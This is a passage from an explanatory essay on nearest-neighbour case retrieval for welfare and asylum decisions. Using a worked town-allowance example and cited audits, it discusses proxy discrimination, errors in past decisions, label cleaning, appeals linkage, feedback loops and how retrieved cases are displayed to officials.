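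With hundreds of features, the distances between cases can also become too alike to be informative. If features are independent and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the summed distance between random pairs is about 0.71/√d of the average distance, where d is the number of features. That is 41 per cent with three features but only 4 per cent with 300, so with 300 the nearest case is hardly nearer than a typical one. Features in real files are usually related, which weakens the effect, but collecting more of them will not necessarily produce better similar cases.

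### Postcodes and other proxies

A similarity measure that leaves out ethnicity or migration background can still match people on those traits. Suppose the town adds 0.3 to the distance when two applicants have different postcodes, and Q has the same postcode as A, B, D and G but not C, E or F. Case G then replaces case E among the five nearest, and the vote for refusal goes from 3–2 to 4–1, although Q's need for care has not changed. If most people in that postcode belong to one ethnic group, the software is largely comparing Q with other members of that group.

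Something similar happened with a points system in the Netherlands. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used three facts to decide which students to check for improper grants: type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, based on postcodes. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, grouped 214,599 students from 2014 by these facts. The system rated 50 per cent of students as high risk in the group it flagged most often, and an estimated 41 per cent of that group had a non-European migration background. In the group it flagged least often, the figures were 3 and 10 per cent.

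In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced 61 million euros in compensation. A similarity measure that used the same three facts would also tend to group students by migration background, although DUO's system did not use kNN.

Language can also be a proxy. A neural network that compares doctors' letters may treat two letters as similar because both are translations or use the same clinic's phrases. The official would find this hard to notice, because the past applicants shown would resemble the current one in some way.

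Using a proxy can be lawful. Holstege and colleagues explain that EU law can allow indirect discrimination if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For instance, if a town has a reason to consider how far an applicant lives from the nearest care service, it could record that distance instead of using the postcode, though the distance might also correlate with ethnicity.

### Facts that nobody recorded

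Two cases can look alike because the record omits what distinguished them. Perhaps the town refused applicant A because a daughter next door already provided the care, while Q has no relatives nearby. They would still be only 0.1 apart in the table, and no choice of weights can correct this.

There is good evidence of such missing facts in medicine. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), by Alur and colleagues, describes a test on pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs to a standard risk score for bleeding. The test swaps the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge the two patients. If physicians had relied only on those nine facts, the swaps should have corrected about as many errors as they caused. Instead, the results were very strong evidence that physicians used other information that helped them choose correctly.

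Officials who meet applicants probably also know things that the form leaves out. In their case it is harder to tell whether the extra information improves decisions, because there is often no later event, such as a medical emergency, to check them against. The difference between A and Q might have been a helpful daughter or an official's prejudice.

### Three tests of a similarity measure

If a separate model makes the recommendation, a measure may retrieve cases that have little to do with how the model works. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, devised or adapted three minimum tests for such measures:

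- The model randomization test ranks all stored cases by similarity to a new one, first using the trained model and then using a model with random numbers. The rankings should be largely unrelated.
- In the identical class test, the most similar stored case should have the same label as the model's prediction.
- For the identical subclass test, the researchers merged the original classes at random into two larger ones and trained a model to tell those two apart. The most similar case should still come from the same original class.

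They applied the tests to logistic regression and neural networks on two collections each of images, texts and tables. The scores are average success rates:

| Similarity measure | Model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance on raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine of last-layer representations | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all layers together | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
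| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The cosine compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes. A gradient shows how learning from a case would change each of the model's fitted numbers. Two cases are therefore similar under the last measure if learning from each would change the model in the same direction.

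Distance on raw inputs fails the first test because it does not depend on the model. Suppose the town's scorecard makes the recommendations and the town uses its own similarity measure to find examples. If someone replaced the points on the scorecard with random numbers, case A would still be the nearest to Q, and the rankings of past cases before and after the change would have a correlation of 1. This is not a problem for kNN on the recorded facts, because it has no separate model to explain.

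Passing the first test shows only that a measure depends on the model to some extent. Last-layer cosine passed overall, but the correlation between its rankings was still 0.60 on one of the two collections of tables. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different criteria can rank the same explanations differently, so the choice of criterion can change which explanations appear most faithful.

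Influence functions did badly on the other two tests because they kept selecting a few stored cases with unusually large gradients, whatever the new case was. This makes them a poor way to find similar cases. Their estimates of influence may still be right, since an influential case need not look like the new one.

### Neighbours that always agree

Gradient cosine has the best scores, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. But its near-perfect result on the identical class test is largely a consequence of how it works. For logistic regression, they show that

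$$\text{similarity}=\cos(r,r')\times\cos(x,x')$$

where x and x′ are the facts of the two cases, and r and r′ are the model's errors on them. An error is the predicted probability of each outcome minus the label, with the model's own prediction serving as the label for the new case. The first cosine is never negative when the labels agree, but can be negative when they differ.

With only two outcomes, the first cosine is always +1 for matching labels and −1 for different ones. For example, if the model gives a refusal a probability of 60 per cent, the errors for refusal and grant are −0.4 and +0.4 if the label is "refused", and +0.6 and −0.6 if it is "granted", so the two pairs of errors point in opposite directions. The second cosine is positive because the town's features are never negative. If a logistic regression recommended refusing Q, all four refusals would therefore rank above all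 three grants. Even case G, the most distant of the seven under the town's measure, would rank above C and E.

Hanawa and colleagues defend the identical class test by citing research in which people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. If a program calls a picture a cat because it resembles a picture of a dog, its users may reject a correct answer. That concern is reasonable for pictures of animals, but in the town's office, Q or the official may need to see a similar applicant who received the allowance. A measure scores well on the test when the cases it selects have the predicted outcome, whether or not the prediction is correct.

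A similarity measure can take account of the model without favouring past cases that agree with it. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, give the example of a model that first checks whether a payment exceeds 10,000 dollars. Payments just above and just below that amount look alike but take different paths through the model. The researchers therefore also compared payments by SHAP values, which estimate how much each fact contributed to the model's score. They showed whether each similar past payment had actually been fraudulent, so any disagreement with the model remained visible.

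Weerts and colleagues compared four similarity measures on four datasets, using simulated analysts who judged an alert by the share of true positives among its neighbours. Similarity in SHAP values worked best on three of the datasets. On fraud data from the Dutch bank Rabobank, the simulated analysts typically needed about 20 or more neighbours to do better than the model's own confidence score. Four real fraud analysts at the bank rated the system's usefulness at 5.64 out of 7, but the researchers did not test whether the system improved their decisions.

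### What people find similar

Even if a measure reflects the model well, people may see no resemblance between the cases it retrieves. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tried to reduce this mismatch for images. They trained a single network both to predict and to find convincing examples, because they thought using a separate model to find the examples would amount to "persuasion rather than justification".

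They collected human judgements by showing crowdworkers a reference image r and asking which of two others looked more like it. Call the chosen image s and the other one o. For each judgement and each labelled image, training reduced a combination of two penalties:

$$\lambda L_{\text{class}}+(1-\lambda)\max\big(d(r,s)-d(r,o)+1,\;0\big)$$

The first penalty is for predicting the wrong class. The second is zero when s is at least 1 closer to r than o is. λ is set to 0.5, which gives both penalties equal weight.

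One task was to tell butterflies from moths in 200 photographs, with 4,000 human judgements of similarity. The other was to recognise pneumonia in 3,166 chest X-rays, with 2,000 judgements. In the main experiment, crowdworkers without medical training saw the nearest example from each class, but not the model's prediction, and chose a class themselves. Their accuracy was as follows:

| How the network chose the examples | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
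|---|---|---|
| Trained on classes and human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Trained on classes only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random example from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |

The ordinary network's examples were no better than random ones for X-rays and much worse for butterflies and moths. That network classified more than 97 per cent of the images correctly in both tasks, so a model can predict very well and still retrieve examples that confuse people. When other participants compared same-class examples from the two networks, they preferred the new network's choices only 53 per cent of the time for insects and 52 per cent for X-rays, and the X-ray result could easily be chance. The large gains in accuracy may therefore come more from the contrast between the two classes than from closer resemblance within one class.

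Liu and colleagues also simulated people with different ideas of similarity. When the simulated person looked only at irrelevant features, the new method hardly improved accuracy (75.9 per cent against 75.3). But when the software paired the nearest example of the predicted class with the furthest example of the other class, the same simulated person was right every time. The software's choice of examples led a simulated person with no understanding of the task to the model's prediction.

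Parts of these experiments do not carry over to case files. People can compare two photographs at a glance, but to compare two care files they must read them and know which differences matter in law, so crowdworkers would be poor judges of similarity. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes asking a qualified and fair-minded "human fairness arbiter" how similar selected people are, then extending those answers to everyone else. This would at least make someone responsible for the measure, although the arbiter could also be biased.

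The experiments also treated each X-ray's label as the correct answer, but a care decision may have no correct answer on record. In the simulations, Liu and colleagues got better results by discarding human judgements that put an image closer to one from the other class than to one from its own. A town that did this would discard judgements that a refused applicant resembled a successful one, even though those judgements could reveal unequal treatment.

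### Explaining the neighbours themselves

A reader may need to know which facts led to a particular recommendation. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that a list of neighbours is often impractical as an explanation when each neighbour has hundreds or thousands of features of unclear importance. They study two additions to the list. A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about the query case that guarantees the same recommendation whatever the other facts are. A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the query case that would receive a different recommendation. In one of their examples, a nearest-neighbour program correctly classifies an image of a handwritten 4, but would classify it as a 9 if 13 of the image's 784 pixels were changed.

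Such explanations can be revealing even with only three features. Under the town's original measure with five equal votes, living alone is a sufficient reason for refusing Q. For anyone who lives alone, cases A, B and D are closer than case E, whatever the person's hours and income. The table contains only three grants, so a majority for a grant would have to include E. The software therefore recommends refusing every applicant who lives alone, including the one who needs 30 hours of care, although living alone is supposed to favour a grant.

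A counterfactual reveals the same fault. If Q shared a household and had 100 euros more a month, the neighbours would be E, C, A, B and F, and the software would recommend a grant, even though both changes ought to weaken Q's claim. A larger case base would probably not produce such a strange result, but nobody would discover the problem from Q's five actual neighbours alone.

The choice of distance also affects how hard it is to find these explanations. Barceló and colleagues prove that, with straight-line distance and a fixed number of neighbours, a computer can find a counterfactual within a given distance in a reasonable time. With the town's distance, which adds up separate differences, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, their programs took less than two minutes on data with hundreds of features and thousands of cases, using one neighbour.

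### More marginal cases

The nearest case is not necessarily the best one for justifying a recommendation. Cummins and Bridge give the example of persuading someone that they are too drunk to drive. Citing a similar person who was over the limit after drinking the same amount is fairly convincing, but citing one who was over the limit after drinking less is more convincing. The second is a more *marginal* case, because it lies between the query case and the point where the outcome changes.

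Cummins and Bridge report an earlier experiment in which an expert preferred the more marginal case to the nearest one in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest case was identical to the query. They then developed simpler ways of finding marginal cases and tested them on data from 127 people in Dublin pubs. One method finds the nearest case with the opposite outcome, then chooses the case with the predicted outcome that is most similar to that opposite case. In comparisons with three other methods, 30 staff and students preferred its choice 61 times out of 90.

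Sixteen of the 30 participants had already heard of marginal cases, but Bridge and Cummins found little difference between them and the others. A more important limitation is that the participants saw only correct predictions. The experiment measured what convinced people, and a marginal case might be just as convincing when the prediction is wrong.

Among Q's five neighbours, the most marginal refusal is case D. The town refused that applicant even though they needed two more hours of care than Q and had 100 euros less income. Case B is much weaker evidence about Q, since its applicant needed fewer hours. The strongest argument for a grant rests on the same reasoning. The town gave the allowance to applicant E, who needed the same care as Q, had the same income and did not live alone. D had a stronger claim than E on all three facts, so unless the files contain a difference that the table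 omits, at least one of the two decisions was wrong.

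## Checking the decisions recorded in past cases

To find out whether the town decided case D or case E wrongly, someone has to open the files.

Suppose the town starts with case A because it is the nearest to Q. The file doesn't mention a helpful daughter next door, but it contains a ruling by the appeal body, which granted the allowance on the same facts a few months after the refusal. Nobody entered this ruling in the case base. Once the town corrects the entry, cases A, C and E are grants and B and D are refusals, so the five-case vote for Q changes from 3–2 for refusal to 3–2 for a grant.

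The correction also reverses the result of the distance-weighted vote, which deleting case A did not do. A grant now wins by about 15.3 to 7.5, because A's ten votes count toward it.

### Why similar cases carry different decisions

An unentered appeal is only one of the possible reasons, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | The decision letter differs from the entry | Correct the entry |
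| Appeal never entered | The appeal body's register contains a later ruling | Keep both decisions, but count the later one |
| Disagreement among officials | The files contain no relevant difference, but different officials decided them | Have experts decide both cases again |
| Change in the law | One decision came before the change and the other after it | Retire the older case or decide it again |
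| Missing fact | A file contains a relevant fact that the case base has no field for | Add the field and fill it in for the other cases |
| Lawful discretion | The law allowed either outcome and the official gave proper reasons | Keep both and mark them as discretionary |

Clerical errors can affect the recorded facts as well as the recorded outcome. *An empirical analysis of credibility assessment in German asylum cases* notes that a mistake by an interpreter or in an interview transcript can make an applicant's account look inconsistent. If an official then rejects the account as not credible, the recorded decision fits the recorded facts, and comparing the entry with the file does not reveal the mistake.

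Some recorded outcomes are not decisions on the merits. In *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, Britain's borders inspector, the ICIBI, found that 22 per cent of all asylum decisions since June 2022 were withdrawn claims that the Home Office had counted as outcomes. Only one of these withdrawals had undergone formal quality assurance. A case base that stored withdrawals as refusals would count them against later applicants, even though no official had judged those claims.

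To tell a missing fact from a disagreement, a reviewer needs all the information the official had. In *Learning to be unbiased*, Emeriau assembled this for 4,141 French asylum applications from 1976 to 2016 by digitising the forms and the applicants' own narratives, along with each decision and an anonymous identifier for the official who made it. Few case bases hold that much. Software might recover some missing facts from case notes. But in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a Canadian child welfare agency's notes and found that they failed to detect how cases developed when this depended on a social worker's discretionary judgement.

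Discretion is the hardest cause to establish afterwards. Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025) did the fieldwork for *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments* in frontline welfare services because little is known about how caseworkers get from the information they receive to a decision. Unless officials write down their reasons at the time, a reviewer may be unable to tell lawful discretion from an arbitrary decision.

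### How often officials disagree

Asylum decisions are useful for measuring how consistently officials decide, because many officials decide large numbers of claims under the same law. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office reported that the unadjusted grant rates of individual judges in New York ranged from 22.9 to 83.3 per cent for one type of asylum application between 2007 and 2014.

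That gap does not show how often two judges would decide the same case differently, because they may have received different kinds of cases. Equal grant rates would not show this either, since two judges who each grant half of the same applications could agree on every case or on none.

Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, tried to estimate how much judges would agree on the same case. They used only applications filed between May 2007 and September 2014 and before a judge was assigned, so the choice of judge could not have influenced who applied. For each application, they randomly picked another judge who was holding hearings on the same day and could have received the case. They could do this for 92,218 applications in the 16 largest courts. They then used a statistical model to estimate each judge's chance of granting the application from recorded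 facts such as nationality, language and filing date.

Only one judge decided each case, so no model can be used to determine the true rate of agreement. Auerbach and Sobel could still calculate that the two judges would have agreed, on average, in between 62.7 and 88.4 per cent of cases. Agreement would be about 73 per cent if the judges' decisions were unrelated once the recorded facts were taken into account. It would be 78.2 per cent if unrecorded evidence, such as how convincing the applicant was, influenced both judges in the same direction as strongly as the recorded facts did. Auerbach and Sobel consider 78.2 per cent a reasonable estimate and conclude that earlier criticism of the judges as partial was largely unsubstantiated.

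The case against reading too much into raw grant rates is a good one. But 78 per cent agreement still means that more than one applicant in five would have had a different result with another judge, which is a lot when the result may be deportation.

Agreement also varied widely between courts. In New York, it was only about 60 per cent, assuming the decisions were unrelated. In West Los Angeles it was over 80 per cent, but judges there granted 8.8 per cent of applications, and two judges who granted that share at random would agree 84 per cent of the time.

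Only 29.6 per cent of the applications ended in a grant and 10.3 per cent in a denial. The rest were abandoned, withdrawn or closed in some other way, and Auerbach and Sobel counted all of these as "not granted". Two judges can therefore be counted as agreeing on a case that neither would have decided on its merits.

Decisions on disability benefits show a similar spread. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) examined judges who hear appeals for the US Social Security Administration. Among 1,062 judges with more than 200 cases in the 2023 fiscal year, the share of claims allowed ranged from 6 to 95 per cent, with an average of 57 per cent. In one office, one judge allowed 91 per cent of claims and another allowed 21 per cent, although the agency normally assigns cases in rotation.

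The inspectors examined the 12 judges with the highest rates and the 12 with the lowest. For most of them, the agency's Appeals Council upheld more than 70 per cent of the decisions it reviewed. The council asks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error or abused their discretion. A grant and a refusal on the same evidence could both pass that test. The inspectors reasonably conclude that an extreme rate does not prove error. But a case base built from these decisions would recommend different outcomes depending on which judge had decided the most similar cases.

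### Random error and shared bias

Officials can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge that comparing officials with their colleagues cannot detect a fault they all share, such as discriminating against the same group. kNN has the same weakness.

Take an applicant who qualifies for the allowance and whose neighbours all qualified too, so that every refusal among them is a mistake. If officials make that mistake with probability p, independently in each case, the chance that at least three of five neighbours are wrong is

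$$P(\text{majority wrong})=\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

Here j is the number of wrong decisions, and the bracket is the number of ways to choose j of the five neighbours. The table compares a random error rate of 20 per cent with a bias that leads officials to refuse 60 per cent of deserving applicants from one group.

| Deserving applicants refused | At least one of five wrong | Majority of five wrong | All five wrong | Majority of 25 wrong |
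|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% | 85% |

With an error rate of 20 per cent, an official who reads five neighbours will usually see at least one wrong decision, but the vote will rarely be wrong. With 25 neighbours, the vote is almost never wrong, because errors in different directions cancel out. Under the shared bias, the errors point the same way and reinforce each other, so moving from five neighbours to 25 raises the chance of a wrongful refusal from 68 to 85 per cent.

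Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, study this kind of averaging mathematically. When labels are independent draws from the same source, the majority eventually settles on the label the source produces most often. This helps when mistakes are occasional, but if officials refuse most deserving members of a group, the majority settles on refusal.

An error rate of 20 per cent is plausible. If each case had one right answer and each judge independently missed it 20 per cent of the time, two judges would agree in 68 per cent of cases, which is within Auerbach and Sobel's limits. The 60 per cent figure is only an illustration, but any rate above 50 per cent has the same effect.

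A *misleading neighbour* is a past case that moves its reader towards a wrong decision, whether or not it agrees with the recommendation. Every case in a list can be misleading in this way. With random errors at 20 per cent, only one deserving applicant in 3,125 would face five refusals, but with the 60 per cent bias, about one in 13 would. An official would probably find five matching refusals more reassuring than a 3–2 split, although for members of that group all five may repeat the same mistake.

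In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, Karr and Ruane (2026) observed something similar in genetics. They trained four kinds of model to tell which of three viruses a short piece of DNA came from, then progressively damaged the training data. The models' accuracy fell steadily and eventually collapsed, with the models assigning almost every piece to the same virus. Agreement among the four models also fell, but then rose again because they had started making the same mistakes. Karr and Ruane therefore warn against confusing certainty with correctness.

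Past decisions can share errors even without prejudice. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) reports that a single official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs was responsible for thousands of inaccurate decisions. If one official decided all five of Q's neighbours, they count for much less than five independent opinions. Storing an anonymous identifier for the official with each case, as in Emeriau's data, would let the town notice this and limit how many votes one person's decisions receive.

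### What the records leave out

Even if every entry were corrected, the records could not show how refused applicants would have managed with the allowance. A similar problem arises when an authority investigates only some people.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 recipients, and 50 in each group have given false information. The authority checks half of the first group and a tenth of the second, and every check detects any false information. It will find about 25 false claims in the first group and five in the second. If the case base records everyone else as "no irregularity", the first group will appear five times as dishonest, and kNN will recommend more checks on people who resemble its members. To avoid this, the authority should store "not checked" as a separate value and check a small random sample from both groups.

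*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) documents several such gaps at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Its analysts search a commercial platform for suitable candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. In about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, the agency had no information on which candidates the platform had filtered out. It kept no record of the analysts' reasons for their choices and did not systematically collect data on what happened after shortlisting.

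The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. A case base built from these records would compare a 60-year-old jobseeker only with younger people. Gender was missing from 24 per cent of the records and country of origin from 14.5 per cent, which would also make it harder to check whether the agency treated groups differently.

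### Automatic cleaning

Reading files takes a lot of work, so an agency may want software to find the bad records. The classic method is an editing rule that the statistician Dennis Wilson published in 1972. For each stored case, the software finds the nearest neighbours among the other cases and marks the case if its label differs from the majority label among them. After testing all the cases, it deletes the marked ones.

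The rule works very well when errors are random. Suppose that it uses five neighbours and that 20 per cent of the decisions on a large group of similar, deserving applicants are wrong. It deletes about 94 per cent of the wrong decisions and only 6 per cent of the correct ones, so the share of wrong decisions falls to about 1.5 per cent. With the 60 per cent bias, it deletes 68 per cent of the correct grants but only 32 per cent of the wrongful refusals, so the share of wrong decisions rises from 60 to 76 per cent.

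The town's seven cases give an extreme example. If the town applies Wilson's rule with five neighbours before correcting A, the rule deletes C, E and F, which are all the grants, and keeps the mistaken refusal. The town would then refuse everyone. If the town corrects A first, the rule deletes A, B, D and G, leaving only grants. The deleted cases then include A, the only one that an appeal body has examined.

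These absurd results are partly due to the small case base. Each case has only six others to compare it with, so the comparison nearly always favours the more common outcome. In a larger case base, a grant would pass the check if the cases most similar to it were also grants, but a correct grant surrounded by wrongful refusals would still fail.

A more cautious approach is to give each case a score instead of deleting it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, use a local disagreement ratio:

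$$r_i=1-\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}[\,y_j=y_i\,]$$

N(i) contains the K_i nearest neighbours of case i, and the score is the share of them with a different label from case i. K_i is the square root of the number of cases with the same label as case i. In the town, K_i is about two for both outcomes.

Before the correction, A's two nearest cases are B and D, both refusals, so A scores 0 and looks sound. E's two nearest cases are A and B, so E scores 1 and looks like an error. A reviewer who followed these scores would open E's file first and might never reach A's.

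Fang and colleagues combine this ratio with other signals, including how hard each item is for a neural network to learn. They tested their system on a large collection of photographs after changing 40 per cent of the labels at random, in equal proportions from each class. It found at least 98 per cent of the errors. This is strong evidence that the method detects random mistakes, but it does not show whether the method would detect habits that officials share.

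Another option is to keep every case but give less weight to those whose outcomes differ from those of their neighbours. *DW-KNN* (Pathak, K and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a range of standard and artificial datasets. Average accuracy was 89.88 per cent, compared with 89.86 for ordinary kNN. On an artificial dataset in which one outcome was 3.6 times as common as the other, the weighted method found 41.0 per cent of the rarer cases, compared with 46.2 per cent for the method it was tested against. Its predictions of the rarer outcome were right more often (94.1 per cent against 90.0). If grants were the rarer outcome, the town would make fewer mistaken grants but refuse more people who qualified.

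Disagreement scores can still help a town decide which files to read first. It should also read some files chosen at random, since otherwise it would be unlikely to find an error like the one in case A.

### Deciding a sample again

Asking experts to decide some past cases again is slower, but it can reveal errors that officials share. The town would draw random samples of both grants and refusals. It would give the experts the full files and the law as it stood at the time, but hide the original decision, the official's name and any recommendation by the software. Two experts would decide each case separately. If both reach the opposite decision to the original official, the town has good grounds to correct the label. If they disagree, the law may have allowed either outcome, and the town should mark the case as disputed. With two new decisions on each file, the town could also measure disagreement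 directly, which Auerbach and Sobel could not do.

The samples need not be huge. If experts overturn 34 of 200 refusals, or 17 per cent, the true rate is probably between 12 and 22 per cent. But if only 20 of those 200 applicants belong to a particular minority, the margin of error for that group is about 16 percentage points either way. A town that suspects bias should therefore sample extra files from smaller groups. It should also choose experts who are unlikely to share the bias.

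US food benefits data include a measure of wrong refusals. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains that the better-known payment error rate covers only households that received benefits, while a separate rate covers households whose benefits a state refused, ended or suspended. In the 2023 fiscal year, 17 per cent of these decisions were inaccurate. The overall rate was 44.5 per cent because it also includes unclear letters, missed deadlines and other procedural mistakes. In 2024, the overall rate was 18.4 per cent in Idaho and 82.3 per cent in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*.

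A refusal can be right even when the letter is faulty, so it would be a mistake to reverse the label of every case counted in the headline rate. The same caution applies to British asylum decisions. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports that the National Audit Office noted "significant or fail errors" in 42 per cent of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025. This figure suggests that the records are unreliable, but it does not measure how many outcomes were wrong.

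Authorities may also neglect such checks when they are short of time. EIN, a British information service on immigration law, reports that an official inspection found asylum units had missed their quality targets for more than two years. The reasons included limited quality assurance and managers' focus on productivity.

### Linking appeals

The town could have avoided the mistake in case A by linking its case base to the appeal body's register. Both need to use the same case number, and the software should import new rulings regularly. The National Audit Office reports in *Four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system* that Britain still has no unique identifier for following a person or case across the Home Office, the courts and local authorities.

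Someone must also record why an appeal succeeded. If the appeal body decided that A qualified on the original facts, the label should change to "granted". If it found only a procedural fault, the old refusal should no longer be counted in the vote, but there is no grant to put in its place. If A won because the need for care had risen to 20 hours by the time of the hearing, the town must update the hours as well as the label, because otherwise the case base would contain a grant at 14 hours that nobody made.

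Withdrawn appeals are harder to interpret. The blog post *A quick one from me on the stats* reports that 37 per cent of British asylum appeals ended when one side withdrew, and that the Home Office does not publish the reasons. The post suggests that the Home Office often withdrew because it could not defend the refusal. That is plausible, but a case base should not record withdrawn appeals as grants without confirmation.

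Published statistics cannot supply the missing information. The Home Office minister Alex Norris said in the written answer *Asylum* (2026) that the latest published data on appeals covered the year to March 2023.

Linking every past case to the outcome of any appeal would still correct only some of the errors. Successful applicants have no reason to appeal, so mistaken grants remain. Mistaken refusals also remain if the applicant lacked the money, knowledge or confidence to challenge them. If one group appeals less often than others, linking appeals could widen the difference between groups in the case base.

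### Expiry dates

A decision that was correct when an official made it can be misleading a few years later. EIN reports that the share of asylum claims granted at the first decision in Britain fell from 77 per cent in the year to September 2022 to 48 per cent in the year to June 2025, largely because a new law required a higher standard of proof. Old grants would therefore make current applicants' prospects look better than they are.

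The town can prepare for such changes by storing the date of each decision and the version of the rules that applied. When the rules change, a lawyer identifies which kinds of cases could now turn out differently, and the software stops using those cases until someone has decided them again.

When a rule becomes stricter, the town has to decide the old grants again or retire them along with the old refusals. The refusals would normally stand under the new rule, so only the grants are in doubt. But if the town removed all the grants and kept all the refusals, nearly every vote would favour refusal.

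Practice can also change while the central rules stay the same. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) followed 130 US immigration judges who decided asylum cases throughout the 2021 to 2026 fiscal years. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. TRAC, a research organisation that analyses government records, notes that the mix of cases and current policy also affect these rates, so the judges may not have become that much stricter on identical claims. Still, an expiry date linked only to new legislation would miss a shift like this, so the town should also watch for changes in how officials decide comparable cases.

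### When recommendations become past cases

If the town adds each new decision to the case base, the software's recommendations can become evidence for later ones. Suppose nobody has yet corrected case A, the official follows the recommendation to refuse Q, and the town stores the result. A second applicant with the same facts now has Q, A, B, C and D as neighbours. Case E has dropped out, and the vote for refusal is 4 to 1 instead of 3 to 2. If the town refuses this applicant and a third with the same facts, and stores both decisions, a fourth will face five refusals out of five. This can happen without any official forming an independent view of these applicants.

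Correcting case A at that point does not change the recommendation for the fourth applicant. Three of the neighbours are refusals that resulted from the original error, and with B they still make four refusals against one grant. If the town had corrected A before deciding on Q, and officials had followed the recommendations, the fourth applicant's neighbours would have been four grants and one refusal. The town therefore has to reconsider, in order, every later decision that relied on A. To make those decisions possible to find, the software should keep a list of the neighbours behind each recommendation.

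The loop can also make officials look more consistent than they are. If they all follow the same software, their decisions will differ less, and the records will no longer show the disagreements that might have alerted the town to a problem.

One precaution is to record whether an official saw a recommendation before deciding, and to count decisions made after seeing one towards new recommendations only once someone has checked them independently. The drawback is that the case base grows more slowly and becomes outdated sooner, especially after a change in the law. To keep it current, the town could have officials decide a random share of new applications without seeing a recommendation and add those decisions immediately. These would still contain the officials' own errors and biases, but not the software's.

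## Showing the cases to the operator

When an official does see a recommendation, the town has to choose which past cases to show beside it. Suppose nobody has yet found the appeal ruling in case A's file, so the software still counts A as a refusal and recommends refusing Q by three votes to two. The town could choose among at least five displays:

| Display | What the official sees | What is missing |
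|---|---|---|
| The two nearest cases | A and B, both refused | The refusal of D and the grants to C and E |
| Only cases that agree with the recommendation | A, B and D, all refused | The grants to C and E |
| The nearest case for each outcome | A, refused, and C, granted | The count of votes |
| All five cases with their distances | Three refusals and two grants | Cases just outside the five, such as F |
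| All five cases without a recommendation | Three refusals and two grants | A suggested outcome |

The first two displays can make a 3–2 vote look unanimous. When the software shows the two nearest cases, this depends partly on chance. If the five neighbours were in random order, the two nearest would both agree with the recommendation 30 per cent of the time, disagree with each other 60 per cent of the time, and both contradict it 10 per cent of the time. When the software shows only cases that agree with the recommendation, every vote looks unanimous.

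The third display has the opposite drawback. Here C is the *nearest unlike neighbour*, the most similar past case with the opposite outcome. The official always sees one refusal and one grant, even if all five neighbours are refusals and the nearest grant is far away. Printing the distances would at least show how far away it is.

Some evidence supports showing distances. On all four datasets that Weerts and colleagues used, simulated analysts who gave nearer cases more weight did better than those who ignored the distances. But Q's nearest case is A, whose record is wrong, so an official who pays attention to distance will be more confident in the mistaken refusal.

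### Justification, neutral support and persuasion

These displays follow different policies. Under *justification*, the software shows cases that support its recommendation, here A, B and D. Under *neutral support*, it selects cases by a rule that ignores the recommendation, such as the nearest case for each outcome or all five neighbours. Under *persuasion*, it selects the cases most likely to make the official accept the recommendation.

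A persuasive display can include an opposing case. To persuade the official to refuse Q the allowance, the software could show A, the nearest refusal, beside F, the most distant grant. F needed 17 hours of care, which makes Q's 14 look insufficient. To persuade the official to grant it, the software could show C, the nearest grant, beside G, the most distant refusal, who needed only 10 hours. Each pair contains one refusal and one grant, so an official who saw only one pair would probably think it balanced. Liu and colleagues' simulations, described earlier, used this kind of pairing to lead a person with no understanding of the task to the model's prediction.

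The town can check whether a display is neutral by reversing the recommendation without changing the case base. If different cases appear, the selection depends on the recommendation. A neutral rule can still mislead. For example, the two-nearest display passes this check but hides the split vote.

Selecting cases to justify a recommendation is appropriate after the official has decided and must give reasons. Before the decision, it leaves out cases that might change the official's mind. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism of methods that explain a model by its most influential training examples. These methods often select examples that are very similar, and *AIDE* proposes contrasting and more varied ones.

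### When a dissenting case is a warning

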